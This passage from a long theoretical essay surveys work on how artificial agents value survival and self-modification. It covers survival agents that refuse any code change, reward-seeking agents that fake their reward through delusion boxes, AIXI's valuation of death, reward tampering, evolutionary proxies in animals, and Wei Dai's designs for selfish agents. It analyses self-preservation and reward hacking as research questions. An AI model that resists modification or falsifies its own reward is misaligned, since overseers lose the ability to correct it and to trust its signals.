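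The survival agent also refuses every lasting change to its code, including improvements. Suppose a bug gives its program a 0.1 chance of lasting the next ten steps and otherwise destroys it at once. Leaving the bug alone has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1. A patched program would be certain to run for all ten steps, but it would score 0 because it isn't the original. The agent therefore keeps the bug. It would accept a temporary change, since running other code for one step and the original for nine scores 9.

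This gives Paul K's question a definite answer. The agent's standard of survival never becomes outdated because the agent won't let its code change, but this also means the agent can't improve that code. How much it gives up depends on what counts as code. The agent can still fit a new battery, and it can still learn, because its experience is stored in its history, not its program. If its designers had stored the alarm level as data, it could change that too. They could even make the code a small interpreter that runs a much larger program stored as data. The agent could then rewrite almost everything about itself and still score 1. So a programming decision that has little to do with survival can make the definition very strict or very loose.

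The survival agent would also refuse the Simpleton Gambit, which Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. The gambit offers an agent a very high reward for changing itself to its own detriment. In the version described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can afterwards take only a default action. A reward-seeking agent that averages 0.6 per step expects a total reward of 6 over ten steps. If the gambit gives 1 per step, the total is 10, so that agent accepts. The survival agent refuses because its code would no longer be the original.

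### When a reward-seeking agent acts like a survival agent

Statement 6, the main link between falsified rewards and survival, is that under certain conditions the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. "Optimal" here means that the agent already fully knows how its environment works.

Two further conditions apply. The agent's code can only ever be the original or a simpleton, which always takes the same action and makes the box report 0. The box must also be able to fake the reward without hiding anything else about the inner environment from the agent.

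While its code is intact, the agent makes the box give a reward of 1. If the simpleton replaces the agent, the reward is 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the code is the original. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

These conditions are very special, especially the limit of two programs. Suppose a third program also kept the box reporting 1. If it protected the box just as well as the original code, the reward-seeking agent would be indifferent to being replaced by it, and if it protected the box better, the agent would prefer to be replaced. The survival agent would score either replacement at 0. The reward-seeking agent protects its supply of reward, and its original code matters only as a means to that.

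Ring and Orseau believe that their argument applies more generally, and that real reward-seeking agents could behave like survival agents in reasonable circumstances. This is plausible in a looser sense, because an agent that can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it keeps running can gain more only by running longer.

Other agents find it harder to combine delusion with staying alive. The agent that seeks a certain series of observations has to replace its real observations with fake ones, so it can't watch for danger. It might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the delusion box. The agent that wants to predict correctly is worse off, because it risks a wrong prediction whenever it looks at the real world. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay intact, but it does not become a survival agent, because staying intact alone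 teaches it nothing.

A robot that has rigged its meter to read 12 volts will therefore still look after its battery if it stops gaining utility when it breaks down and its other sensors can warn it of trouble. But if its utility function counts entries in a log that will keep recording 12 volts after the robot has broken down, the fake reading removes its reason to stay in working order.

### What death is worth to AIXI

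In Ring and Orseau's special case, an agent that loses its code loses all its reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that death already has a value of zero in the standard AIXI model, although nobody designed it that way.

At each step, AIXI assigns probabilities to the observations it might receive next, and these can add up to less than 1. This is because some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

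L = 1 − Σ P(e | history, action)

The sum runs over every possible next observation e, which includes a reward. If the agent gives its only two possible observations probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, its chance of dying is 0.1. Its policy chooses actions only in response to observations, so it cannot act again without another one. This agent needs no survival proxy, because it is alive for as long as observations keep arriving.

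Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent behaves as though death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Whether it chooses to live then depends on how high its other rewards are. Suppose it can either live for ten steps with a reward of 0.6 at each, or die now. Living is worth 6 and dying is worth 0, so it chooses to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −4 but leaves dying at 0, so the agent chooses to die.

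Adding a constant to every utility normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every option gains or loses the same amount. Here, though, the constant applies only to the steps the agent lives through. A designer can prevent the reversal by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it with the others. Ten steps of death would then be worth −10, and the agent would again prefer to live.

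Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, and will seek certain death if all rewards are negative. They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety measure, since the agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

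The choice of scale also affects Ring and Orseau's conclusion. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the delusion box can give at most 0, which is also the value of death, so the agent has no reason to prefer a perfect delusion to dying. If rewards run from −2 to −1, it prefers to die. An agent that falsifies its reward will therefore try to survive only if its designers chose a scale on which the fake reward is higher than the value of death.

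### Why survivors become confident

The longer AIXI survives, the safer it believes itself to be, even if the danger hasn't changed. Suppose an agent considers two possible worlds equally likely. In one, every step carries a 10% chance of death. The other is identical except that nothing can kill the agent. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. After ten steps, the agent gives the dangerous world a probability of about 26%, and after fifty about 0.5%, even though each new step in that world would still carry a 10% chance of death.

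Martin and colleagues prove in general that AIXI's belief in a risky world never rises relative to its belief in the safe version of the same world. The only event that could favour the risky world is the agent's own death, and it can't learn from that. The agent applies Bayes' theorem correctly. If many agents started with even odds of being in either world, nearly all those still alive after fifty steps would be in the safe one. The few survivors in the risky world would be just as confident that they were in the safe one, but they would be wrong.

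This confidence extends only to risks the agent has taken. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe, and may go on believing that it would be fatal. Similarly, a robot that has often rewritten its own code without harm will come to think rewriting is safe, while one that has never tried may remain wary, and either could be wrong about the real danger.

### Death or ignorance

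Missing probability may have nothing to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor. The missing probability would then represent ignorance about what comes next, and the agent could judge each plan by the worst outcome consistent with that ignorance.

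The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability is interpreted as death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

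If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst reward the agent can expect is 1, because this environment has no reward of 0. The risky policy guarantees at least 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. The chance of an extra 1 at each step adds 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3. The policy is therefore worth 4/3, and the agent chooses it. When 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the two interpretations give the same values.

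Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to a much wider range of utility functions. On the death interpretation, these functions assign a utility to both histories that end and histories that go on forever. A designer can then choose what death is worth to the agent instead of accepting a default of zero, but still has to decide whether to treat the missing probability as a chance of death.

### Hibbard's reply

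Hibbard accepts that agents whose utility depends only on their observations will use the delusion box. He proposes basing utility on an inferred model of the world instead, as in the example of the dogs in the kitchen.

A small artificial example shows why such an agent would avoid deluding itself. The agent can observe a true-or-false variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. It scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so its average score is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it feeds itself fake observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5.

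The robot with the meter would reason in the same way. If it made the meter always read 12 volts, it would lose the warning that the battery was failing, and it would be no more confident that it was in working order, because it would know that the reading was fake.

Hibbard demonstrates this with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. One limitation is that an agent in a fully predictable world no longer needs observations once its model is accurate, so it loses nothing by faking them. The approach also depends on the agent having an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that agents with bad models have simpler problems than self-delusion, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting themselves in the head.

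### When the agent has to infer its own condition

Hibbard's examples concern the state of the outside world, whereas a robot that values survival has to infer its own state. Standard AIXI is poorly suited to this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who does not expect anything in the game to rewrite their mind. Hibbard's own proof that an agent won't modify itself likewise assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program.

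The most direct solution is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail when an adversary picks the actions, even in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. They do not know whether it would fail if the agent picked its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of an earlier agent that uses reflective oracles, but because that agent assumes unlimited computing power, they are unsure how it would treat improvements to itself.

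Even a robot with a good model of itself has to store that model somewhere. Majha and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for its beliefs could edit a stored belief, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as favourable. They did not simulate either edit. Whether such an edit is worthwhile depends on how the robot scores its plans. A robot that scores them by what it will believe next year should make itself believe that it is in working order. But a false belief gains nothing for a robot that scores them by its present estimate of whether it really will be in working order, so Hibbard's reply works only for this second kind of robot.

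Everitt and colleagues also studied agents with belief-based rewards in their paper on reward tampering. They found that an agent has no reason to influence its predictive model if it plans as though its present model will keep choosing its actions. An agent that accounts for future changes to the model may want to preserve it. Both results assume that the model affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. This is reasonable if the agent's task is to collect diamonds. But a robot's predictive model is part of the robot, and a robot with a corrupted model is not in working order. Editing the model can therefore directly change the condition that the robot is trying to infer, which the results don't cover.

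Even without tampering, the robot has to examine itself with parts that may be faulty. Suppose it is 90% confident that it is sound and runs a self-test. A sound robot passes 98% of the time, but a failing one passes 90% of the time because its faults often affect the test. After a pass, the robot's confidence rises only to 0.882/0.972, or about 91%. If a technician's separate test also passes sound robots 98% of the time but passes failing ones only 10% of the time, a pass raises the robot's confidence to 0.882/0.892, or about 99%. Basing utility on an inferred state removes the robot's motive to deceive itself, but the robot still needs evidence that doesn't depend on the part being tested.

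*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent that learns a single model of itself and its environment. The agent records its observations and how much utility followed each of its past actions, and learns to predict these utility values for new actions. It can use these predictions to judge an improvement that it could not fully simulate. Hibbard gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings rise with search depth regularly enough to predict how well a deeper-searching program will play before anyone builds it. Hibbard doubts that anyone could prove such an agent safe, and expects to rely on statistical confidence instead.

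A robot built this way could estimate the effect of a new battery from its earlier repairs. But its own record can't include a repair that permanently destroyed it, so repairs in general will seem safer with each risky one it survives. It has to observe other robots to learn which repairs are fatal.

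## The view from evolution: survival proxies fail outside the conditions that shaped them

Natural selection can produce a safeguard against a danger only if inherited differences helped some ancestors survive that danger better than others. No ancestor rewired its own tongue or hunger, so tailcalled expected evolved creatures to be unprepared for such changes.

This answer relies on two further claims. The first is that selection gave animals proxies, when it might have given them only a desire to survive and have descendants, and left them to work out how. The second is that these proxies fit ancestral conditions so closely that a change in the animal can make them fail.

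### Why selection attached value to proxies

Selection favours the animals that leave the most descendants, yet animals also enjoy food. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an animal that cared only about offspring would have too little evidence to learn which way of feeding produced the most. Suppose a litter survives with probability 0.6 on one feeding ground and 0.4 on another. An animal raises one litter on each, then settles where its litter survived, choosing at random if the results were the same. It will settle on the worse ground 40% of the time. A taste for food instead gives it feedback at every meal, and that taste was shaped by the survival and reproduction of many earlier individuals. Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue, which could not calculate to the end of a game and so scored positions partly by the pieces left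 on the board.

Robson's other paper of that year, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), studies a bandit problem, in which an individual chooses repeatedly among gambles with unknown odds. An individual whose utility follows the rate at which consumption produces expected offspring can adapt quickly to any odds, using a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. (Robson's scenarios show how such tastes could have evolved; Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that they ignore several relevant ideas from contemporary evolutionary theory.)

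This complicates tailcalled's answer, because selection did prepare animals for one kind of novelty. A taste for food still helps an animal when food is found in new places or getting it involves new risks. But it depends on food doing for the body what it did before, and self-modification can change that.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain how strong such a taste should be. In their model, an agent can eat or decline to eat. Eating leads to success, meaning survival long enough to reproduce, with probability p, and declining leads to success with probability q. Success has a utility of 1, failure has 0, and the act of eating has a utility of y, whatever follows. The agent doesn't know p and q but estimates them from signals, and it eats if

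y + (estimate of p) > (estimate of q)

If the agent always interprets its signals correctly, the best value of y is 0, so it should care about eating only for the sake of success. If it makes systematic mistakes, a different y can partly correct them. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y makes the agent indifferent exactly when eating and declining are equally good on average.

In one example, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is random noise, also uniform between 0 and 1, which the agent treats as the true value. So on average it overrates going without food. With no taste for food, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste, y = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time.

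The taste for food corrects a specific mistake under specific conditions. If going without food became less dangerous, so that q rose to 2/3, an agent with the same taste would succeed about 60% of the time, while an agent without it would succeed 67% of the time. Samuelson and Swinkels mention "anachronistic utility functions" as a reason many people struggle not to overeat now that food is abundant.

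Samuelson and Swinkels explain why selection would add a taste instead of correcting beliefs. A slightly stronger liking for carrots takes only a small mutation, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does for the body would take far more trial and error. An individual also can't learn the connection between particular nutrients and healthy births quickly enough. Similarly, in Rayo and Robson's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), evolutionary history establishes that food is good, and the individual learns where to find it.

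An agent of this kind values success, and it also values eating for its own sake, because its ancestors could not reliably work out that eating contributes to success. It therefore does not fit either reading of a proxy neatly.

### Homeostasis as reward

Tailcalled thought that homeostasis fitted expected utility theory loosely. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) connects the two much more closely. Its model combines homeostatic regulation with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring the most reward.

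The model describes the body by a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood glucose. Let h_i be the present level of quantity i, and h*_i its set point, the ideal level. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points:

D(H) = ( Σ |h*_i − h_i|^n )^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the quantities, H is the list of their present levels, and m and n are constants that control how steeply the drive rises. If an outcome such as a meal changes the levels by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

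r = D(H) − D(H + K)

In a simple example, a single quantity has a set point of 100, n is 4 and m is 2, so the drive is the square of the quantity's distance from 100. Each meal adds 6 units.

| Level before the meal | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 96 | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| 96 | 102 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 102 | 108 | 4 | 64 | −60 |

The first meal is very rewarding, the second is slightly rewarding, and the third is a punishment, so the agent stops after two.

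Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises reward in this sense also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. For any path that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = D_0 − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D_0 is the drive at the start and γ is the discount factor. The first term is fixed, so the only way to get more reward is to reduce the total drive. Suppose the agent starts at 90, eats a meal of 6 units and then one of 4, with γ at 0.9. Its reward is 84 + 0.9 × 16 = 98.4. If it waits one step before starting, the reward falls to about 88.6. Without discounting, both paths earn 100, and so does a path on which the agent nearly starves before it recovers, because each rise in drive is a punishment that a later fall repays in full.

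So homeostasis can be written as the maximisation of a sum of rewards. But the proof holds for any set point, healthy or not. Suppose an operation left the agent with a body that functioned best at 110. At that level its drive would be 100, and it would earn a reward of 100 by returning to the old set point, so following the optimal policy would make it ill. The robot with the new battery has the same problem if its alarm level stays at 11 volts.

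The set point can also shift while the body's needs stay the same. Keramati and Gutkin represent very palatable food by adding a bonus T to the reward for eating it. When the drive is the squared distance from the set point, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. A bonus of 60 with meals of 6 units therefore makes the agent behave as though its set point had risen from 100 to 105. In their simulations, agents with access to such food settled above the true set point and ate more in total.

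Their model keeps the set point fixed, which they list as a limitation. They suggest that a set point that adapted to experience could explain drug tolerance. Some evidence is consistent with this. According to *The dark side of emotion*, rats that could give themselves cocaine for six hours a day took more of it from day to day, while rats with one hour of access did not. The amount of brain stimulation needed to produce a rewarding effect also gradually rose in the six-hour group. This threshold rose before cocaine intake did, and it had not returned to its starting level by the next session.

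An agent that could choose its own set point would have an even easier option, which is to redefine its current level of 90 as ideal. Its drive would drop from 100 to 0, and if its reward were the size of that drop, it would receive a reward of 100 without eating anything. The hedonistic agent does much the same when it installs a utility function that always returns 1.

The model also depends on the body staying as it is. An animal can't learn to avoid a lethal temperature by experiencing it, so Keramati and Gutkin tested whether their agent would keep away from extremes it had never experienced. The agent started 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit at a time. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the furthest any strayed was 61 units. The agent can reach an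 extreme state only through a long run of bad steps, and it usually learns from the early ones and turns back. A modification to the body can skip those steps. An animal that replaced its liver with something that didn't work would go from health to mortal danger in one move, with no mild discomfort to learn from first.

### Failures in practice

Mammals, including humans, generally can't perceive the oxygen in their blood and instead sense rising carbon dioxide "as a proxy for low oxygen" (McKnight, Bønnelycke and colleagues, 2025, *Cognitive perception of circulating oxygen in seals*). This works when someone holds their breath, because carbon dioxide builds up as oxygen runs down. It fails in a storage tank filled with nitrogen, an atmosphere our ancestors didn't regularly encounter. A worker who climbs in still breathes out carbon dioxide normally and may pass out with little warning,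 so people who enter such spaces need oxygen meters.

Biologists call it an *evolutionary trap* when a cue that once led animals to good choices now leads them to bad ones. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach that is usually the sea, but street lamps can draw them towards the road instead.

Other experiments come closer to Paul K's question than the tank and beach examples do, because they altered the animal rather than its surroundings. In one described by Keramati and Gutkin, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and provided a yellow one. For one group, pecking the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and those animals soon took it up. For the other group, it sent the same amount of water straight into the stomach through a tube. Those animals never took up the yellow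 key, although it gave them the water they needed.

The water from the tube did relieve their thirst. Further tests showed that animals stopped drinking once they had received a certain total, whether by mouth or by tube. So their internal measure of thirst still worked, but they failed to recognise water from the tube as a remedy. Keramati and Gutkin propose that an animal estimates K, the effect of food or drink on its body, from taste and smell. A tube bypasses the mouth, so the estimate is zero. Saccharin produces the opposite error, since it tastes nourishing but contains no calories. Their theorem holds only if the estimates are right on average.

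Electrical stimulation of the brain can override hunger more completely. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied hungry rats that could press a bar for food and had access to rewarding stimulation in one of two brain regions. *On the neural computation of utility* cites research of this kind to show that rats will give up their only chance to eat that day for brief, intense bursts of stimulation to the lateral hypothalamus. Rats have also crossed an electrified grid and run uphill over hurdles to get stimulation. They seek it even when they haven't been deprived of anything, and they don't tire of it as they would of food.

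*The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) found evidence that rats still have an appetite when they choose stimulation over food. Food-deprived rats chose between stimulation and food, and water-deprived rats chose between stimulation and water. The rats that preferred stimulation to food also preferred it to water. But when the experimenters delivered stimulation regardless of what the rats did, the rats ate and drank almost as much as usual. They neglected food only when they had to choose between it and stimulation. Hunger may even have made stimulation more attractive. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that food deprivation often caused a major increase in self-stimulation at sites that also controlled feeding.

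Keramati and Gutkin's formula for palatable food suggests why the rats don't stop. The apparent set point rises by T/(2K), where K is the nourishment in the reward, so it rises further when the reward contains less nourishment. Stimulation contains none, so K is zero, every press earns T, and pressing never becomes a punishment.

A rat that used reward only as evidence of nourishment should have learned from its empty stomach that the lever wasn't feeding it. The rats' behaviour looks more like that of an agent whose goal is the reward signal, though they may just be unable to make the inference. These experiments show how an evolved creature behaves after such a change, but the rats did not choose their electrodes, so we can't tell whether a creature that understood the change would have agreed to it.

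### Changes that animals handle well

Other changes to the body cause no trouble, even when the individual has never experienced them. The best demonstration is a salt experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). The experimenters repeatedly showed rats a metal lever, accompanied by a sound, then squirted a salt solution three times as strong as seawater into their mouths. The rats found this disgusting and soon learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever signalled sugar, and a third signalled nothing.

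After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state none of the rats had ever been in. The next day, the rats saw the salt lever again but received no salt. They approached it at once, sniffed it, nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. The rats tasted the solution in their new state only later, when they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as before. Once their salt levels were back to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

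An animal that stored a fixed value for each cue could not do this, because it would have to taste the salt again and revise that value gradually. The rats seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever meant salt with the current state of their bodies. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the value of salt reverses in a similar way. Another 6 units is a punishment of 36 for a body at its set point of 100, and a reward of 84 for a body at 90.

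Earlier experiments had found the same reversal with other cues. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes how rats that had tasted a bitter or sour flavour mixed with salt sought out the flavour by itself when they became short of salt. Brain recordings are consistent with this. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt normally reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after salt depletion it produced larger peaks than sugar did.

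The rats adjusted their behaviour immediately to an internal state they had never experienced, but this is a weaker counterexample to tailcalled than it looks. Robinson and Berridge note that wild animals often run short of salt, so the rats' ancestors had long faced this state. For tailcalled's answer, whether a change recurred among an animal's ancestors matters much more than whether the individual has experienced it. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* calls it the only food known to switch between punishment and reward according to the state of the body.

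Diving seals allow a test of this idea. They regularly risk running out of oxygen underwater, so relying on carbon dioxide would be dangerous. McKnight and colleagues reasoned that selection should strongly favour any ability to sense oxygen directly. Their seals swam from a breathing chamber to an underwater feeder and back, and chose how long to stay down. The round trip was 60 metres, according to one reading of the set-up.

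*Accumulation of CO2 limits energy gain in freely diving grey seals* (Bønnelycke, Kershaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the gas mixtures that six young grey seals breathed: ordinary air, air with 11% oxygen instead of 21%, air with 50% oxygen, and air with 8% carbon dioxide, about 200 times the normal amount. The seals' dives were shorter when they had less oxygen in their blood and longer when they had more. Carbon dioxide did not affect how long they dived.

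Bønnelycke and colleagues found that breathing extra carbon dioxide still slowed the seals' energy gain, probably because the seals needed longer at the surface to get rid of it. The evidence on other marine mammals is more mixed. *Effects of carbon dioxide accumulation on post-dive physiological recovery in odontocetes*, a paper on toothed whales, cites earlier reports that carbon dioxide can signal the end of a dive. Even so, the seals are good evidence for the evolutionary account, because the researchers used that account to predict an unusual ability and then found it.

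Some animals rebuild nearly their whole bodies. A caterpillar chews leaves, while the butterfly it becomes drinks nectar through a long tube. Its appetite changes along with its mouth. This is a far more drastic change than a new battery, but butterflies have gone through it for many generations, and those whose appetites didn't change to suit their new bodies left no descendants.

The immune system shows how a survival proxy can work in the conditions that shaped it and fail outside them. It protects the body by attacking what is foreign, so it must recognise what belongs. As immune cells develop, the body destroys many of those that react strongly to its own proteins. During pregnancy, a mother's immune system usually tolerates a fetus that carries foreign proteins from the father. A transplanted kidney can carry proteins that are no more foreign, yet the recipient's immune system will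 normally attack it unless drugs prevent this. Our ancestors' immune systems encountered pregnancy in every generation but never a transplanted kidney. Like the robot's new battery, the transplant is a repair that improves the chance of survival but sets off an alarm.

Selection has also produced signs that recalibrate themselves. Robson compares utility to a voltmeter, which gives a useful reading only if its range suits the voltage. Suppose an animal has to pick the larger of two amounts of food but can tell only whether each is above or below a threshold. If both fall on the same side, it guesses. With the threshold at the median amount, it picks wrongly 25% of the time. If food becomes scarcer, so that 90% of amounts fall below the old threshold, it picks wrongly 41% of the time until the threshold moves to the new median. Experiments suggest that animals do adjust in a similar way. Rats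 switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than rats that had always received the large one.

A robot with an alarm of this type would adapt to a 10-volt battery without anyone's help. It would also adapt to a 12-volt battery that was slowly dying, because each lower reading would become normal. Recalibration corrects the scale of a sign but doesn't show whether the sign still indicates the right thing.

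### What the answer leaves open

One risk is that people apply tailcalled's answer only after the fact. If the salt-deprived rats had ignored the lever, someone could easily have said that their condition was out of distribution. The answer is testable only if we can say in advance which changes count as out of distribution. A reasonable criterion is whether an organism's ancestors repeatedly faced the same condition, and this gives the right result for salt, seals, butterflies and kidneys.

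Even then, the evolutionary view predicts only that a proxy may fail after an unfamiliar change. Many such changes are harmless. Artificial hips are new in evolutionary terms, but people who have them still get hungry when they need food, because the operation doesn't affect the link between hunger and food. When a change does break a link, its novelty doesn't show how the proxy will fail. The body may raise no alarm at a danger, as with nitrogen, or raise one at something helpful, as with a transplant. An animal may not register the benefit of water given through a tube, or may find stimulation from an electrode rewarding though it brings no benefit. Predicting which of these will happen requires knowing how the particular proxy works.

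The answer also doesn't settle what a changed creature *should* do. Transplant patients are surely right to take drugs that suppress their immune systems, because they value staying alive and treat rejection as a false alarm. The right choice is less obvious for an agent that also values the proxy for its own sake.

Suppose Samuelson and Swinkels' agent can repair its own judgement, so that it knows that going without food leads to success one time in three. Its taste for food was useful only because its judgement was poor. If it keeps the taste, it will eat whenever p + 1/3 is greater than 1/3, where p is the chance that eating leads to success. This is practically always. The table compares its chance of success with its score under its present utility function, which adds 1/3 for eating.

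| Version of the agent | Chance of success | Score by its present utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement, taste for food | 0.525 | 0.784 |
| Sound judgement, taste for food | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| Sound judgement, no taste for food | 0.556 | 0.778 |

A realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, would repair its judgement and keep its taste for food, because that option scores highest by its present standard. It would then be less likely to survive and reproduce than before the repair. Removing the taste as well would give it the best chance of surviving and reproducing, but that option scores lowest of the three. Evolution explains why the agent has a taste for food. It is a separate question whether the agent should now be guided by that taste or by the survival and reproduction it once served.

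## The view that survival is undefined until the self is defined

So far, every agent in the discussion has had at most one successor, so it was fairly clear whose survival was at stake. Paul K's second question removes that assumption. If a technician can copy the robot, merge it with another robot or rebuild it part by part, a better voltmeter won't help, because nothing specifies which machine to measure.

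If two machines have an equal claim to be the robot, a person can leave open whether the robot has survived, but an agent that maximises expected utility can't, because its utility function must give a number to every outcome. Someone has to choose a rule for what counts as survival, and the ordinary meaning of the word allows several rules that would lead the agent to make different choices.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

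People seem to care more about themselves than about others. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai (2011) asked how a designer could build an agent that does the same, and found three possibilities in existing theory.

In the perception design, utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as it does for AIXI. In the description design, utility depends on the state of the world, and the utility function contains a detailed description of the agent that is fixed when the agent is created. In the narrowing design, utility also depends on the state of the world, but the utility function changes. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation, until it cares only about itself.

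A drastic change affects each design differently. Suppose the robot moves into a new body that runs on a fuel cell and has no voltmeter. If it has the perception design and its utility depends on a voltage reading, the utility function has no reading to evaluate. If its utility is a reward signal instead, any body that delivers the signal is adequate. Copying the robot creates another problem, because the designer wrote the function for one stream of perceptions and there are now two.

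The description design still works in a new body, but the result depends on what the designer wrote down. If the description includes the chassis's serial number, moving to a new chassis counts as death. If it lists only the main features of the program, two copies would both count as the robot. The survival agent, which accepts only its original code, is about as strict as this design allows.

Changes to the body matter least in the narrowing design, which identifies the self by what a system has observed. A successor with a new body and new code still counts if it has the robot's history of observations. Two fresh copies count equally until one sees a red wall and the other a white one, after which neither cares about the other. Dai's sketch does not cover a successor that has lost its memory and so has no record of the observations in its past.

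### Two copies and one choice

Less drastic changes can also cause problems. In the discussion below the post, Dai described an egoist with the perception design who is about to split into two copies. One copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

Suppose the egoist thinks it equally likely to find itself as either copy. If the chooser takes the 1 unit, the egoist expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the chooser gives the other copy 2 units, it expects 0.5 × 2 = 1. So before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to give the 2 units. But the chooser is also an egoist, and it will take the 1 unit because taking is worth 1 to it and giving is worth 0. The egoist can foresee this, so it has a reason to turn itself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

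The same conflict arises over survival. In an invented example, two copies of the robot each have an independent 0.80 chance of lasting the year. One of them finds a repair kit, which would raise its own chance to 0.85 or the other's to 0.95. A finder that cares only about itself will keep the kit, and the chance that at least one copy lasts is then 1 − 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.97. If the original robot wanted at least one copy to last, it would want the finder to give the kit away, since that makes the chance 1 − 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.99.

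This complicates the argument that an agent will protect its goals. Omohundro's book lover gets more of what it values if its successor values the same thing. Here, giving both successors the original's exact utility function causes the problem, because "me" refers to a different machine in each. To keep what it wanted, the robot has to rewrite the function, perhaps by replacing "me" with "any robot descended from this one". Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out, since its model contains one agent with one history and no copies.

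Dai's original argument used a different case, the counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 1 unit of money. On heads, it gives the agent 10 units, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and being one that refuses is worth 0. After the coin lands tails, however, both designs refuse to pay, because an agent with the perception design rules out the world where the coin landed heads, and an agent with the narrowing design stops caring about the version of itself that saw heads.

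Neither design therefore has reflective stability, which an agent has if it would keep its way of deciding when given the chance to change it. The description design can have it if the agent also uses updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that use versions of this theory keep their properties over time. One reader doubted that the mugging had a right answer. The copying case is more convincing because both copies really exist and somebody gets the pleasure.

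An artificial agent with the narrowing design would fix the problem by freezing its values, writing its present, selfish utility function into a description that no longer changes. Dai points out that a person might instead decide that it was a mistake to let observations change their values, and rewind them. Anyone who rewound their values to before the first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai did not know which was right. Under expected utility theory, the agent should freeze its values, because it judges both options by the values it has now. For the same reason, a person who distrusts their present values might not be satisfied with that answer.

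### Pointing to the self

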